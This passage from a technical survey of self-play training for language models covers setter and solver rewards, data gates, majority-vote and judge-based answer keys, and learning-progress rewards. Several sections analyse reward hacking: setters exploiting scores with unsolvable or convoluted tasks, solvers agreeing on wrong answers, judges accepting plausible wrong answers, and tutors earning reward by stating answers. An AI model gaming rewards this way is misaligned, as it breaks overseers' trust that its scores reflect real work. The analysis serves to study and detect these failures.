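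The guarantee applies only at equilibrium and only if the store ranks environments by their true regret. The basic method has no antagonist, so the ranking has to come from the solver's own results. Many reinforcement-learning systems train a second network, the value function, to predict the score a solver will get. Jiang and colleagues use this prediction in two estimates of regret. The first averages the amounts by which the solver beat the prediction and ignores the cases where it didn't. The second subtracts the prediction from the highest score the solver has ever achieved in that environment. They warn that the first is highly biased because it depends on the current policy, and offer the second as a partial correction.

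### Luck that looks like regret

Luck can make all of these estimates show room to improve where there is none. In the coin-flip task from earlier, with a new toss on every attempt, no policy can average more than 0.5. A solver that averages 0.5 therefore has a true regret of zero, but the estimates give nonzero values.

| Estimate of regret | Coin-flip task |
|---|---|
| True regret | 0 |
| PAIRED: antagonist's best of four attempts minus protagonist's average | 0.44 |
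| Gur and colleagues: better score minus the average of the two, one attempt each | 0.25 |
| Jiang and colleagues: average of the positive prediction errors | 0.25 |
| Jiang and colleagues: highest past score minus the prediction | 0.50 |

The PAIRED figure is high because at least one of four guesses is right 94% of the time, while the protagonist's average is 0.5. If the scores in the useful environment are success rates, the same estimate initially gives that environment 0.80. This falls to 0.20 once the protagonist also succeeds 80% of the time, and the coin-flip is then the better choice for the setter. PAIRED used the best attempt because it reduced noise in the setter's reward and gave more credit for difficult but solvable mazes. Subtracting the protagonist's average from the other solver's average would remove the bias, but a few attempts give only a noisy estimate of each average.

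This probably matters little in mazes, where the walls and the goal are fixed. It would matter much more for software tasks if a setter could write tests that pass at random. An auditor can check for the problem by giving both solvers many more attempts at the highest-regret tasks and comparing their averages.

### Regret that training cannot remove

Even when regret is calculated exactly, the solver may be unable to eliminate it. For example, a maze may have a fork with the goal down one of the two paths, no visible clue, and time to try only one. The setter places the goal in advance, so in each version of the maze some policy scores 1. If the solver goes left half the time, it averages 0.5 and has a regret of 0.5 in both versions. If it favours one side, its regret rises in the version where the goal is on the other. So 0.5 is the lowest worst-case regret it can achieve, however long it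 trains.

Now suppose the setter can also build ordinary mazes in which the solver's regret is 0.3, and that practice would reduce this to 0. A setter that maximises regret will keep building forks, because their regret is higher, at 0.5. The solver already has a minimax-regret policy, so the conclusion of PAIRED's theorem holds, but the equilibrium is degenerate because the solver never practises the mazes it could learn. A store that ranks environments by regret has the same weakness, because it would fill up with forks.

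Another theorem in the PAIRED paper applies when every outcome is either a success or a failure and the gap between the two is larger than the differences within each. If a single policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible, then a minimax-regret policy does too. The fork does not meet this condition, because no single policy succeeds in both versions. Designers should therefore be most concerned about tasks that hide information the solver needs, which for a language model includes ambiguous questions with one arbitrary answer in the key. They can supply the missing information or limit how often the setter uses tasks whose regret has not fallen after repeated practice.

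### Scoring an environment by how much the solver changes

The most direct way to avoid such tasks would be to test the solver before and after training on each environment, but this takes many extra attempts. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much training on an environment changes the solver's parameters, which takes fewer attempts. A later section covers rewards for learning progress in language models.

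PACE scores an environment by the squared size of the parameter change it produces in the solver, divided by the step size α. This estimates how much the training step raises the solver's expected score. By the same approximation that Foster and colleagues' theorem starts from, a step of size α along the gradient g raises the expected score by about α|g|², and the step changes the parameters by αg, so the two quantities are equal. The solver attempts a random environment, and the software computes a provisional update and measures its size. The environment enters the store if it scores higher than the lowest-ranked one there.

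Yuan and colleagues compared PACE with four methods that use random or edited environments, training each method ten times. They report interquartile means, which exclude the highest and lowest quarters of the results. On 12 test mazes, PACE succeeded in 96.4% of attempts, compared with 80.8% for the next best method, ordinary level replay. It also succeeded in 72.3% of attempts on mazes of 51 by 51 squares, after training only on mazes of 15 by 15. These results are strong evidence that PACE chooses well among random mazes. In Craftax, a more complicated survival game, PACE scored 0.694 and the next best method 0.618, but the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.532–0.850 and 0.361–0.832), so the difference could easily be chance.

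The measure can also reward changes that don't improve the solver. Its derivation assumes that each update follows the true gradient, and Yuan and colleagues describe it as motivation rather than an exact account of training. In practice, an update based on a few attempts also contains noise, so training on a coin-flip can change the parameters without improving anything. Forks are a problem even without noise. Training on a fork with the goal on the left makes the solver go left more often, and training on the opposite fork reverses the change, but PACE would count both updates as progress.

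Yuan and colleagues left a comparison with PAIRED to future work. Their environments came from a random generator, which can't learn to exploit the score, but a setter trained to maximise parameter change could, for example by alternating between the two forks.

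## Deciding which tasks and answers enter training

Scores like regret or parameter change rank tasks, but the designer still has to decide how to check that a task is sound and where its correct answer should come from. A data gate rejects unsuitable tasks, such as programs that crash. Answers can come from running a program, from a vote among the solver's own attempts, or from another model.

Choosing tasks and choosing answers are separate decisions because a sound task can come with a wrong answer. In Python, round(2.5) returns 2, since Python rounds a half to the nearest even number. A solver that learned to round halves up will answer 3. A program that prints round(2.5) runs without error and prints the same thing every time, so it passes any reasonable check of the task. But if the answer key is set by a vote among attempts, and most of them give 3, the solver still trains on a wrong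 answer.

### Varying the gate and the rewards

Pu and colleagues tested the two choices separately in *Survive or Collapse*. They had one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, write short Python programs and predict their output, and they varied three parts of the scheme.

- The gate. When on, it admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. When off, it admits anything the software can parse.
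- The solver's reward. The grounded version compares each answer with the program's real output. The self-consistency version pays the share of sixteen attempts that agree with the answer.
- The setter's reward, which is one minus the solver's accuracy over eight attempts. The grounded version measures accuracy against the real output, and the ungrounded version against whatever output the setter claimed.

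They then repeated the experiment in a mini-language with 15 operators, two integer variables and a single integer output. Its interpreter is deterministic, and the model had not seen the language before.

| Setter's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python accuracy | Mini-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | on | 0.67 | 0.63 |
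| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | on | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the gate mattered far more than the rewards. A solver trained with the gate but without true answers came within four points of one trained with both, while training without the gate collapsed even when true answers were used. The mini-language gains are less certain, because the test had only 150 expressions and a standard error of about four points, but the fall to 0.18 is much too large to be chance.

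The ungated runs collapsed in two ways. Solvers with the self-consistency reward settled on shared wrong answers, the degenerate equilibrium described in the opening section. This happened in both languages, so it doesn't depend on faulty Python programs. Solvers with the grounded reward collapsed only in Python, where the setter filled the training pool with programs that have no single right output because their results depend on random ordering, the display of decimals or side effects. In the mini-language, which can't express such programs, these solvers stayed near their starting accuracy.

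Running a program twice is a fairly weak check that it is deterministic. A program that prints two words in random order gives the same output both times half the time. Running it eight times would reduce that to less than 1%. The gated training runs stayed stable anyway, so the setter evidently didn't learn to exploit this weakness.

Without the gate, and with a self-consistency solver, a grounded setter led to a faster collapse than an ungrounded one. Pu and colleagues suggest that a grounded setter writes cleaner programs, so the solver's attempts converge more easily, whether or not they are right. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one pair of runs, and in the mini-language the solver with the grounded setter ended with the higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. They also argue that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous programs, which would predict the opposite. The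 result does show that giving the setter true answers doesn't protect a solver whose own reward depends on agreement.

### How much a gate can leak

Real gates are imperfect, so Pu and colleagues also let through a fixed fraction of the programs that failed the check. They used an ungrounded setter and a self-consistency solver, and found an early threshold and a late one.

At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on separate validation programs fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Validation accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but at 40% it was 0.004. Even this collapse did not show in a broader score averaged over several kinds of task, which was still slightly above its starting value at 40% (0.329 compared with 0.313) and fell below it only at 70%.

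The share of bad tasks in training can be much higher than the leak rate. Suppose 90 of every 100 proposed programs fail the check. A 5% leak admits 4.5 of them alongside the 10 sound ones, so nearly a third of the admitted programs are bad. This may be one reason self-play seems to tolerate fewer errors than training on a fixed set of tasks. Pu and colleagues report that, in fixed-task training, other researchers recovered most of the usual gain using a verifier with up to 15% wrong labels. Pu and colleagues attribute self-play's lower tolerance to leaked tasks also influencing what the setter writes next.

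In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. By step 450, accuracy had dropped to 0.42, compared with 0.67 for the strict gate. That is hard to reconcile with the run that leaked 5% from the start and lost almost no accuracy. Ordinary variation between runs could explain the difference, so a designer shouldn't treat 5%, or any other figure in the sweep, as a safe limit.

### Rewarding agreement on a wrong answer

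A self-consistency reward can go wrong on a sound task. Suppose a solver makes sixteen attempts at the round(2.5) program. Training compares each attempt's reward with the group average, which is 0.46 in this example.

| Answer | Attempts | Reward for each | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (wrong) | 10 | 0.625 | +0.16 |
| 2 (correct) | 4 | 0.25 | −0.21 |
| 2.5 (wrong) | 1 | 0.0625 | −0.40 |
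| 3.0 (wrong) | 1 | 0.0625 | −0.40 |

The update makes 3 more likely and 2 less likely, so the majority grows in the next round. Once all sixteen attempts produce 3, each earns the maximum reward of 1, even though accuracy is zero. Majority voting has the same effect. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and finds that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder.

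A gate cannot prevent this, because nothing is wrong with the task. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by majority vote on AIME25, a set of competition problems with definite answers. The majority answer was nearly always wrong, yet the share of attempts giving the most common answer approached 100% while accuracy fell to zero. A strict gate is therefore not sufficient in general, although it was in every gated run by Pu and colleagues. Their solver started at only 14% accuracy, but its mistakes on short programs were perhaps scattered enough that the correct answer was still the most common one on many tasks.

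*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tests the role of wrong labels more directly. Training on majority votes improved a model at first, but its performance later dropped sharply, after the votes had already become less accurate. When the researchers removed only the wrong votes, performance stayed stable. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys other safeguards, which discard uncertain votes or intervene when correct answers start to disappear from the model's attempts. These safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

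### Why majority votes often work

Despite these failures, training on majority votes often achieves most of the gain from training on true answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to batching, in which every task contributes to one shared update of the model's parameters. At ordinary batch sizes, a task's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, so a wrong label has little effect unless many other wrong labels push in the same direction.

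The first training batch for one model contained 76 problems whose majority answer was wrong. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the combined update would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of them. In a separate test, they reversed about 20% of the true labels. Reversing labels at random did not change the direction of the expected update. When they instead reversed the labels of the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, the cosine between the expected update and the true update dropped to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The cosine was negative when they reversed 31% of the labels by this rule.

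The cancellation gives only partial protection. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-attempt vote on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with true answers. The experiment also used a varied set of existing problems, and a trained setter could remove the protection by writing many tasks that trigger the same mistake. If a whole batch involved rounding halves, the wrong labels would reinforce one another instead of cancelling.

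### R-Zero: a curriculum built on votes

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses majority votes in a full self-play scheme for mathematics. The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the key. The setter earns the midpoint reward from the five-task example, but with v as the share of attempts that match this key instead of true accuracy. This reward is highest when five attempts match the key, even if the key is wrong. The setter is also penalized for questions that closely resemble others in the batch.

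Only questions with v between 0.3 and 0.7 enter the solver's training data. The lower limit acts as a rough quality check, because very low agreement often means the question is ambiguous. Without the filter, the average score on general reasoning benchmarks dropped from 31.2 to 26.7. However, the filter can't identify a clear question with a popular wrong answer.

The table shows results for a four-billion-parameter model. "Correct keys" is the percentage of majority-vote answers that matched those from Google's Gemini. The last two columns come from a version in which one model played both roles.

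| Solver training steps | Maths average | Correct keys | Maths average, one model | Correct keys, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.6 | – | 42.6 | – |
| 15 | 48.1 | 71.0 | 47.3 | 63.4 |
| 30 | 48.4 | 56.2 | 47.0 | 46.6 |
| 45 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 45.6 | 32.6 |
| 60 | 46.5 | 42.2 | 43.9 | 33.8 |

Most of the improvement came in the first 15 steps. After that, the questions got harder and the answer keys less accurate. The figures for the first three iterations were 79%, 69% and 63% with GPT-4o as the annotator and a different sample of questions. The exact level is therefore uncertain, but both series fall steadily.

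Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong keys are the main cause of the eventual decline. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked when about 71% of its keys were correct and then got worse, while the four-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49% were correct. They suggest that training only on self-generated data also reduces variety and amplifies the model's biases. This fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that the error rate matters less than whether the errors are shared. But the comparison between models doesn't rule out wrong keys as the main cause, because larger models may tolerate more of them. Repeating the later iterations with corrected keys would be a better test.

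### Peer prediction and the limits of paying for agreement

Economists met the same difficulty when paying people for judgements that nobody can check, such as labels for images. Peer prediction pays each worker according to how their reports compare with other workers' reports. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) explains that the payment has to encourage workers to make an effort and report honestly what they find.

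A reward of 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement fails because two workers who answer "yes" to everything always agree. This is an uninformative equilibrium, like the babbling equilibria described earlier, but here it earns a higher reward than honest work.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's remedy scores two workers on several items. Each earns 1 if they agree on an item that both judged, and loses 1 if their answers on two different items match, where a match carries no information. Suppose half the items are truly "yes", and a worker who makes an effort is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the other worker's. Honest workers agree on a shared item with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and on different items with probability 0.5, so each earns 0.18 on average.

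| What both workers do | Agree on the same item | Agree on different items | Pay for agreement alone | Pay with the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make an effort and report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Always say "yes" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Guess at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Say "yes" if the picture is bright | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

In 2016, Shnayder and colleagues extended the approach to questions with more than two possible answers, using information about which answers tend to occur together.

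The deduction makes constant and random answers worthless, but the last row shows that workers who judge pictures by brightness alone can still earn more than honest workers. If half the pictures are bright, these workers always agree on a shared item and agree only half the time on different ones. The theory excludes this case by assuming that workers have no such signal to coordinate on.

That assumption is doubtful when the attempts all come from one language model, because they share habits as well as knowledge. Answering 3 to round(2.5) is one such habit, and since the model gives other answers to other tasks, the deduction would barely reduce its reward. The comparison is still useful in an audit. If a solver's attempts agree as often across different tasks as within one task, its answers probably no longer depend on the tasks.

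### Judges that reward plausible answers

Votes help little with essays or advice, where two good answers rarely match, so many schemes ask a model to mark each answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested such a judge on school arithmetic, where the true answers are known. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered questions and judged its own answers without seeing the answer key. Training then made accepted answers more likely than rejected ones. Zhou had the model answer briefly, without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that the judge could accept.

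After two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Acceptance did not inflate when the reward came from the answer key instead, so the judge-based reward was responsible. The same inflation appeared in three of five runs with a Gemma model, so it is a real risk but not inevitable.

If a is the solver's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects, the gap between acceptance and accuracy is

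(1 − a)f − am.

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, where a is the model's accuracy. At 20% accuracy it could reach 80 points, and Zhou observed 74. When the model could reason first and was right 84% of the time, the gap was only 9 points. The gap is a particular concern in self-play, because a setter that makes tasks harder lowers the solver's accuracy and gives it more room to exploit the judge.

Adding judges did not solve the problem. Zhou combined models from three developers into a panel that accepted an answer only if all three models did. The panel accepted 44% of wrong answers on average before training and 65% after. When Zhou used the panel as the training reward, its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and a fourth judge not used in training also accepted more of them.

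Changing the order of the judge's work was much more effective. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers even when the prompt told it to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. Zhou also trained a solver with a stricter reward, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the solver's answer. This prevented inflation, as the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the solver's accuracy stayed flat.

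This fix requires a judge that can solve the task. Zhou's judge was right about 93% of the time because it could reason, while the solver could not. On programming tasks, Zhou selected the judge's preferred answer out of sixteen. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge did slightly worse when it wrote its own solution first, with the gap growing from 0.59 to 0.64. With an eight-billion-parameter judge, the gap shrank from 0.38 to 0.23. If the judge is a copy of the solver, comparing their answers amounts to a self-consistency reward, and both may make the same mistake, such as answering 3 to round(2.5).

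### Judges inside the training loop

Some schemes use a model judge both to filter questions and to supply rewards. In *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a single three-billion-parameter Qwen model acts as setter, solver and judge. The setter's reward is the average of three scores between 0 and 1: the judge's rating of the question, one minus the solver's average mark, and a score for correct formatting. Only questions that the judge rates 0.7 or above enter the solver's training pool.

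The gate is necessary because the setter can earn the same reward for an unsolvable question as for a good one. Suppose an unsolvable question gets a quality rating of 0.2 and its answers average 0.1. If the format is correct, the setter earns (0.2 + 0.9 + 1)/3 = 0.70. A good question with a rating of 0.9 and an average mark of 0.8 earns (0.9 + 0.2 + 1)/3, which is also 0.70, but the gate rejects the unsolvable one. In the experiments, removing the gate lowered the average across 22 benchmarks from 59.9 to 56.2, a larger loss than from freezing any of the three roles.

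Training rewards the judge only for writing its score in the correct format, not for scoring accurately. Freezing the judge still lowered the average to 57.2, possibly because unreadable scores disrupted the training of the other two roles. Nothing in the scheme corrects a judge that overrates plausible answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues report improvement for more than 250 steps, so the lack of correction did not ruin training, but Zhou's results are a reason to check such a judge against known answers.

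*J-Zero* trains its judge on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer should beat the setter's, since only the solver trains to answer well. In the other, an answer assembled from solved subtasks should beat one written in a single attempt. The researchers checked these assumptions with an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8. It preferred the solver's answer in 88% of cases at first and about 66% later. It preferred the assembled answer in 21% of cases in the first iteration, fewer than half in each of the first three, and 70% to 80% later. So in the early rounds, the second kind of pair mostly taught the judge the wrong preference.

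The method still worked well. The next table shows averages for a four-billion-parameter model on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

| | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| *J-Zero* with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| *J-Zero* | 54.4 | 20.8 |

*J-Zero* improved for ten iterations, while R-Zero peaked after two. Training the judge clearly helped, especially on open-ended tasks, but *J-Zero* had much of its advantage over R-Zero even with a frozen judge. That judge was an existing eight-billion-parameter reward model, larger than the solver, and R-Zero had nothing comparable. The researchers used the benchmark scores to decide when to stop each method, so the results for all trained models may be slightly too high.

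### Taking answers from a document

Giving the voting model more information can also make its majority vote more reliable. In *DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026), the setter writes questions based on a document. A copy of the solver reads the document and answers each question eight times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. The solver then learns to answer from the question alone. PasoDoble, described earlier, gives its setter a similar advantage.

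*DARC* also separates the setter's training from the solver's. In ordinary self-play, the setter adjusts to a solver that then changes. Suppose the solver gets 38% of the current questions right and the setter's target is 50%. The setter learns to write easier questions. But if the solver meanwhile improves enough to answer 62% of the original questions, the setter should have made them harder. Fan and colleagues prove that this reversal can happen in a simple model, and they saw question difficulty swing back and forth when they reproduced R-Zero. To avoid this, they train the setter against a fixed solver to write questions at a requested success rate of 80%, 50% or 20%. They then freeze the setter and train the solver on its questions in order of difficulty.

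*DARC* raised a four-billion-parameter base model's average across nine benchmarks from 41.9 to 52.2, while R-Zero raised it to 48.2. The document-based answer keys seem to account for only a small part of *DARC*'s gain. When Fan and colleagues replaced them with majority votes, the mathematics average fell from 66.7 to 65.0 and the general average from 34.1 to 33.6. On questions where having the document made a difference, it helped this model in only 50.9% of cases, and in 39.2% when the document was long.

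*DARC* discards a key if fewer than 30% of the eight votes support it. The published prompts ask for multiple-choice answers, and on a question with four options this threshold removes almost nothing, because eight random votes fall below it only if they split evenly, about 4% of the time. A stricter threshold would remove more guesses, but it would also discard some hard questions with correct keys.

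### Signs to watch during training

The gap between reward and true accuracy gives the earliest warning. In Pu and colleagues' leak experiment, this gap nearly tripled at a leak rate that left validation accuracy almost unchanged. Measuring it requires some true answers. For programs, the designer can compute these even if the reward doesn't use them. For other tasks, a small set of problems with known answers is enough, provided the answers are kept out of both the reward and the judge's prompt, as they were in Zhou's experiments. With 200 such problems, the standard error of the accuracy is at most 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a gap of the size Pu and colleagues saw.

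A small gap is normal. In Wilson and colleagues' majority-vote run, the gap grew from 0.09 to 0.15 while the model was still improving. Agreement that rises without a matching gain in accuracy is more worrying. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports this pattern on competition problems, where the majority's share of attempts grew much faster than it did in training on true answers.

With Pu and colleagues' strict gate, the share of proposed tasks that entered training eventually dropped below 1%. In the fully grounded run, learning slowed after about 160 steps, when the solver came to rely on stored tasks, and stopped after about 440. Pu and colleagues attribute the low share to a lack of new tasks at the right difficulty, not to the validity check, and loosening the gate did not help. The share rose only in runs where the solver had collapsed, probably because old tasks had become hard for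 it again. A sudden rise in the share is therefore a reason for an auditor to check the solver's accuracy.

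## Tying tasks to a target and to measured learning

Even with a sound data gate and correct answers, a setter can fill the training pool with tasks that don't help with the problems the designer cares about. Bailey and colleagues saw this when they trained a solver on 3,323 target theorems in Lean. In one run, the setter could write theorems on any subject and earned reward only for their difficulty. It wrote many theorems that the solver could prove in some attempts, and Lean checked every proof, so the solver never learned from a wrong answer. But the solver proved no more of the target theorems than one trained without a setter.

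Counting proved theorems would hide this failure. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) models mathematics as a network of related theorems and shows that, if the network is well connected, the number of proved theorems grows exponentially even when the setter moves through it at random. Chen and Li also point out that real setters tend towards artificially complex theorems, which add to the count but are of little use.

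Researchers have tried three ways of tying the setter's reward to the target problems. They base the reward on a model's rating of how relevant a task looks, on the solver's measured improvement after training on the task, or on an estimate of that improvement calculated in advance. Another approach, which takes less compute, leaves the reward unchanged and gives the setter documents or human-written examples to work from.

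### A guide that judges relevance

In Self-Guided Self-Play, the method that Bailey and colleagues propose, the setter sees one unsolved target theorem and writes a simpler theorem that should help to prove it. A third model, the guide, then rates the result. All three models start as copies of the same seven-billion-parameter Lean model. The guide gets a little extra training so that its ratings come in a readable format, and then stays frozen. The setter's reward is

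difficulty × guide score.

The difficulty is 1 − s, except that it drops to 0 if every attempt fails or if s is among the highest 30% in the batch. For the guide score, let r be the theorem's relevance to the target, from 0 to 5, and c the complexity of its conclusion, from 0 to 4. Let d be 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 if not. The score is

r + (2 − c) + (1 − d),

which can reach 8. It is 0 if c is 3 or 4, whatever the relevance.

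The table works through three invented theorems without unnecessary premises, assuming that none falls in the excluded 30%.

| Theorem | s | Relevance | Complexity | Guide score | Reward without guide | Reward with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful lemma | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Convoluted | 0.125 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Tidy but unrelated | 0.125 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.875 | 3.5 |

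The guide removes the reward for the convoluted theorem. Because the two terms are multiplied, a setter can't make up for a guide score of 0 by making the theorem harder. But the guide score itself is a sum, and a tidy theorem gets three points for tidiness alone, so the unrelated theorem earns as much as the useful lemma. A designer could fix this by multiplying by relevance as well. In the experiment, the average guide score started high and stayed there, so the setter probably didn't drift far toward unrelated theorems.

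### What the guide added

Bailey and colleagues trained for about 200 rounds, with eight attempts at each theorem per round, and counted a target as solved if the solver proved it at any point. They fitted a curve to this count and extrapolated it to estimate the share of targets each method would eventually solve.

| Version | Estimated or observed result |
|---|---|
| Full method | ceiling of 67.1% |
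| No guide | ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen setter, no guide | worse than both, but better than no setter |
| No target shown, no guide | no better than no setter |
| Full method, with CISPO training the solver | no better than CISPO with no setter |

The last row is the CISPO training failure described in the opening section.

As described in the opening section, the theorems from the version without the guide came to have long "or" conclusions after about four million generated outputs. Fewer than 10% of the targets have such conclusions. A statement of the form "A or B or C" is true if any one part is true, so it is probably an easy way to write something provable that the solver often fails to prove. The degenerate setter supplied more usable training tasks than the full method, yet the solver proved fewer targets. A rising number of usable tasks is therefore not evidence that training is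 going well unless progress on the targets rises too.

With the guide, the theorems stayed about as short and simple as the targets. One late example assumed an ordering of a triangle's sides, a step needed to prove the target by cases. However, Bailey and colleagues wrote the guide's instructions after a long trial run in which they read the generated theorems and told the guide to mark down the flaws they found. The final instructions explicitly mention "or" clauses. The guide's success against these clauses shows that a frozen model can enforce a known rule over a long run, but it is weaker evidence that the guide would detect a new kind of bad theorem.

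The evidence that the guide helped the solver is also modest. The two estimated ceilings differ by 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 theorems. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main run's curve to random halves of its data, the ceiling varied by 1.1%, and they advise caution about smaller differences. The gap is larger than that, but if both ceilings are uncertain by 1.1 points, their difference is uncertain by about 1.6 points, which is as large as the gap itself. Refitting one curve also doesn't measure how much results would vary between training runs. The full method led throughout training, which supports a real benefit, although a lead in a running total tends to persist.

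Showing the setter an unsolved target seems to have mattered more. Training with a setter that saw targets but had no guide clearly beat training without a setter, while training with a setter that had neither did not.

The full method's estimated ceiling was 7% higher than that of the best training method without a setter. It also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that this baseline never solved, but the comparison favours the full method because it used twice as many generated outputs, and a second run of the baseline would probably have solved some of those targets too. The seven-billion-parameter solver eventually solved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each, but by then it had made well over a thousand attempts at the targets that were hardest for it.

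Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of task that helps will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide on which tasks came shortly before a target was solved. In their main run, the solver trained on more of a target's related theorems as it got closer to proving the target. This would happen if the theorems helped, but also if the solver was improving in general and found both the target and the simpler related theorems easier.

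### Paying the setter for the solver's improvement

SOAR, a method by Sundaram and colleagues, tests whether the setter's questions are useful instead of asking a model to judge them. It trains copies of the solver on the questions and rewards the setter if the copies get better at real problems. These are the problems described earlier, which the starting model failed in all 128 attempts. The setter never sees them. It gets the same general prompt every time and must learn from its reward which questions help.

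The method has one training loop inside another.

1. The setter writes 256 questions with answers, which the software divides into four sets of 64.
2. In the inner loop, four copies of the solver train on each set for ten steps, making 16 short training runs in all.
3. Each copy attempts 64 hard problems drawn from the training half of the collection.
4. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning updates the setter, and every question in a set receives that set's reward.
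5. The software discards the copies. But if the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01, a copy trained on the best set becomes the new solver.

The reward for question set X is

R(X) = accuracy after training on X − accuracy before,

averaged over the four copies. If the solver gets 1 of the 64 problems right beforehand and the copies average 2.5 afterwards, the reward is 1.5/64, or 0.023. The comparison always uses the current solver, so questions that have already done their work stop earning anything. In one run, the reward fell after each replacement of the solver and recovered as the setter found more suitable questions.

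To compare this with an ordinary difficulty reward, Sundaram and colleagues trained other setters on the restricted 1 − s reward. They drew 128 questions from each setter and used them, along with the hard problems, to train a fresh solver. The table shows the percentage of separate test problems solved within 32 tries, with the standard deviation between runs. HARP and OlympiadBench, like MATH, are collections of competition problems.

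| Extra training questions | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 8.2 ± 1.0 | 6.9 ± 2.7 |
| From a setter rewarded for difficulty | 14.1 ± 7.5 | 9.6 ± 2.1 | 9.1 ± 5.2 |
| From a setter rewarded for improvement | 19.1 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 | 9.0 ± 4.0 or 11.1 ± 2.9 |
| 128 human-written MATH problems | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 11.9 ± 0.9 | 14.6 ± 1.4 |

The two OlympiadBench figures in the third row are for setters trained on MATH and on HARP. The improvement reward did better on MATH and HARP. Extra computation does not explain the gain on MATH, because making four times as many attempts at the hard problems raised the result only to 12.4%. The human-written problems gave even better results, especially on OlympiadBench, so the case for the method is strongest where no such problems exist.

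The difficulty reward was also less reliable. One of the three setters trained on it wrote questions that produced little or no progress on any of the three collections. None of the eight setters trained on improvement failed this way. That fits the theory, but if one of the eleven setters were to fail at random, it would be one trained on difficulty 27% of the time.

The evidence on variety is much stronger. Sundaram and colleagues measured it with the Vendi score, which estimates how many substantially different questions a collection contains. For 128 questions, the untrained setter scored 34.9, the improvement setters 32.0 and 34.7, and the difficulty setters 10.8. The difficulty setters' answers were correct more often, 55.5% of the time compared with 36.5%. This makes sense, because a wrong answer key often leads to s = 0, for which they got no reward. For a solver stuck near zero,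 varied questions seem to have helped more than reliable answers.

The comparison covers only one difficulty reward, which used 32 attempts per question. According to the formula in the section on equilibria, that reward is highest at a success rate of about 0.11. A reward that favoured easier questions might have done better for such a weak solver. The untrained setter's best runs were also about as good as those of the trained setters. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that training mostly made the setter write good questions more often, without teaching it to write a new kind.

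It is hard to earn the improvement reward with a set made up entirely of bad tasks. Sixty-four coin-flip questions would earn nothing on average, because practising them doesn't help with real mathematics. But a set with 60 good questions and four coin-flips earns almost as much as one with 64 good questions. Every question in a set receives the same reward, so the four useless ones are only weakly discouraged. The reward also measures learning after only ten training steps, or slightly more once the solver has improved, so it undervalues questions whose benefits appear later.

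### When a learning reward favours giving the answer

A reward for measured learning depends heavily on the test. *The Assistance Dilemma* examined this by training models as tutors. The tutor discusses a mathematics problem with a simulated student, a frozen eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and is rewarded for how much the student improves. An earlier method tested the student on the same problem with the conversation still visible, so the easiest way for the tutor to earn the reward was to state the answer for the student to copy.

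The researchers changed the test in two ways. The student now attempts a variant of the problem, with new numbers or a different story, and the software hides everything the tutor said. Only the student's own messages remain. If p is the student's success rate before the conversation and q the rate after it, a student that improves earns the tutor

(q − p)/(1 − p),

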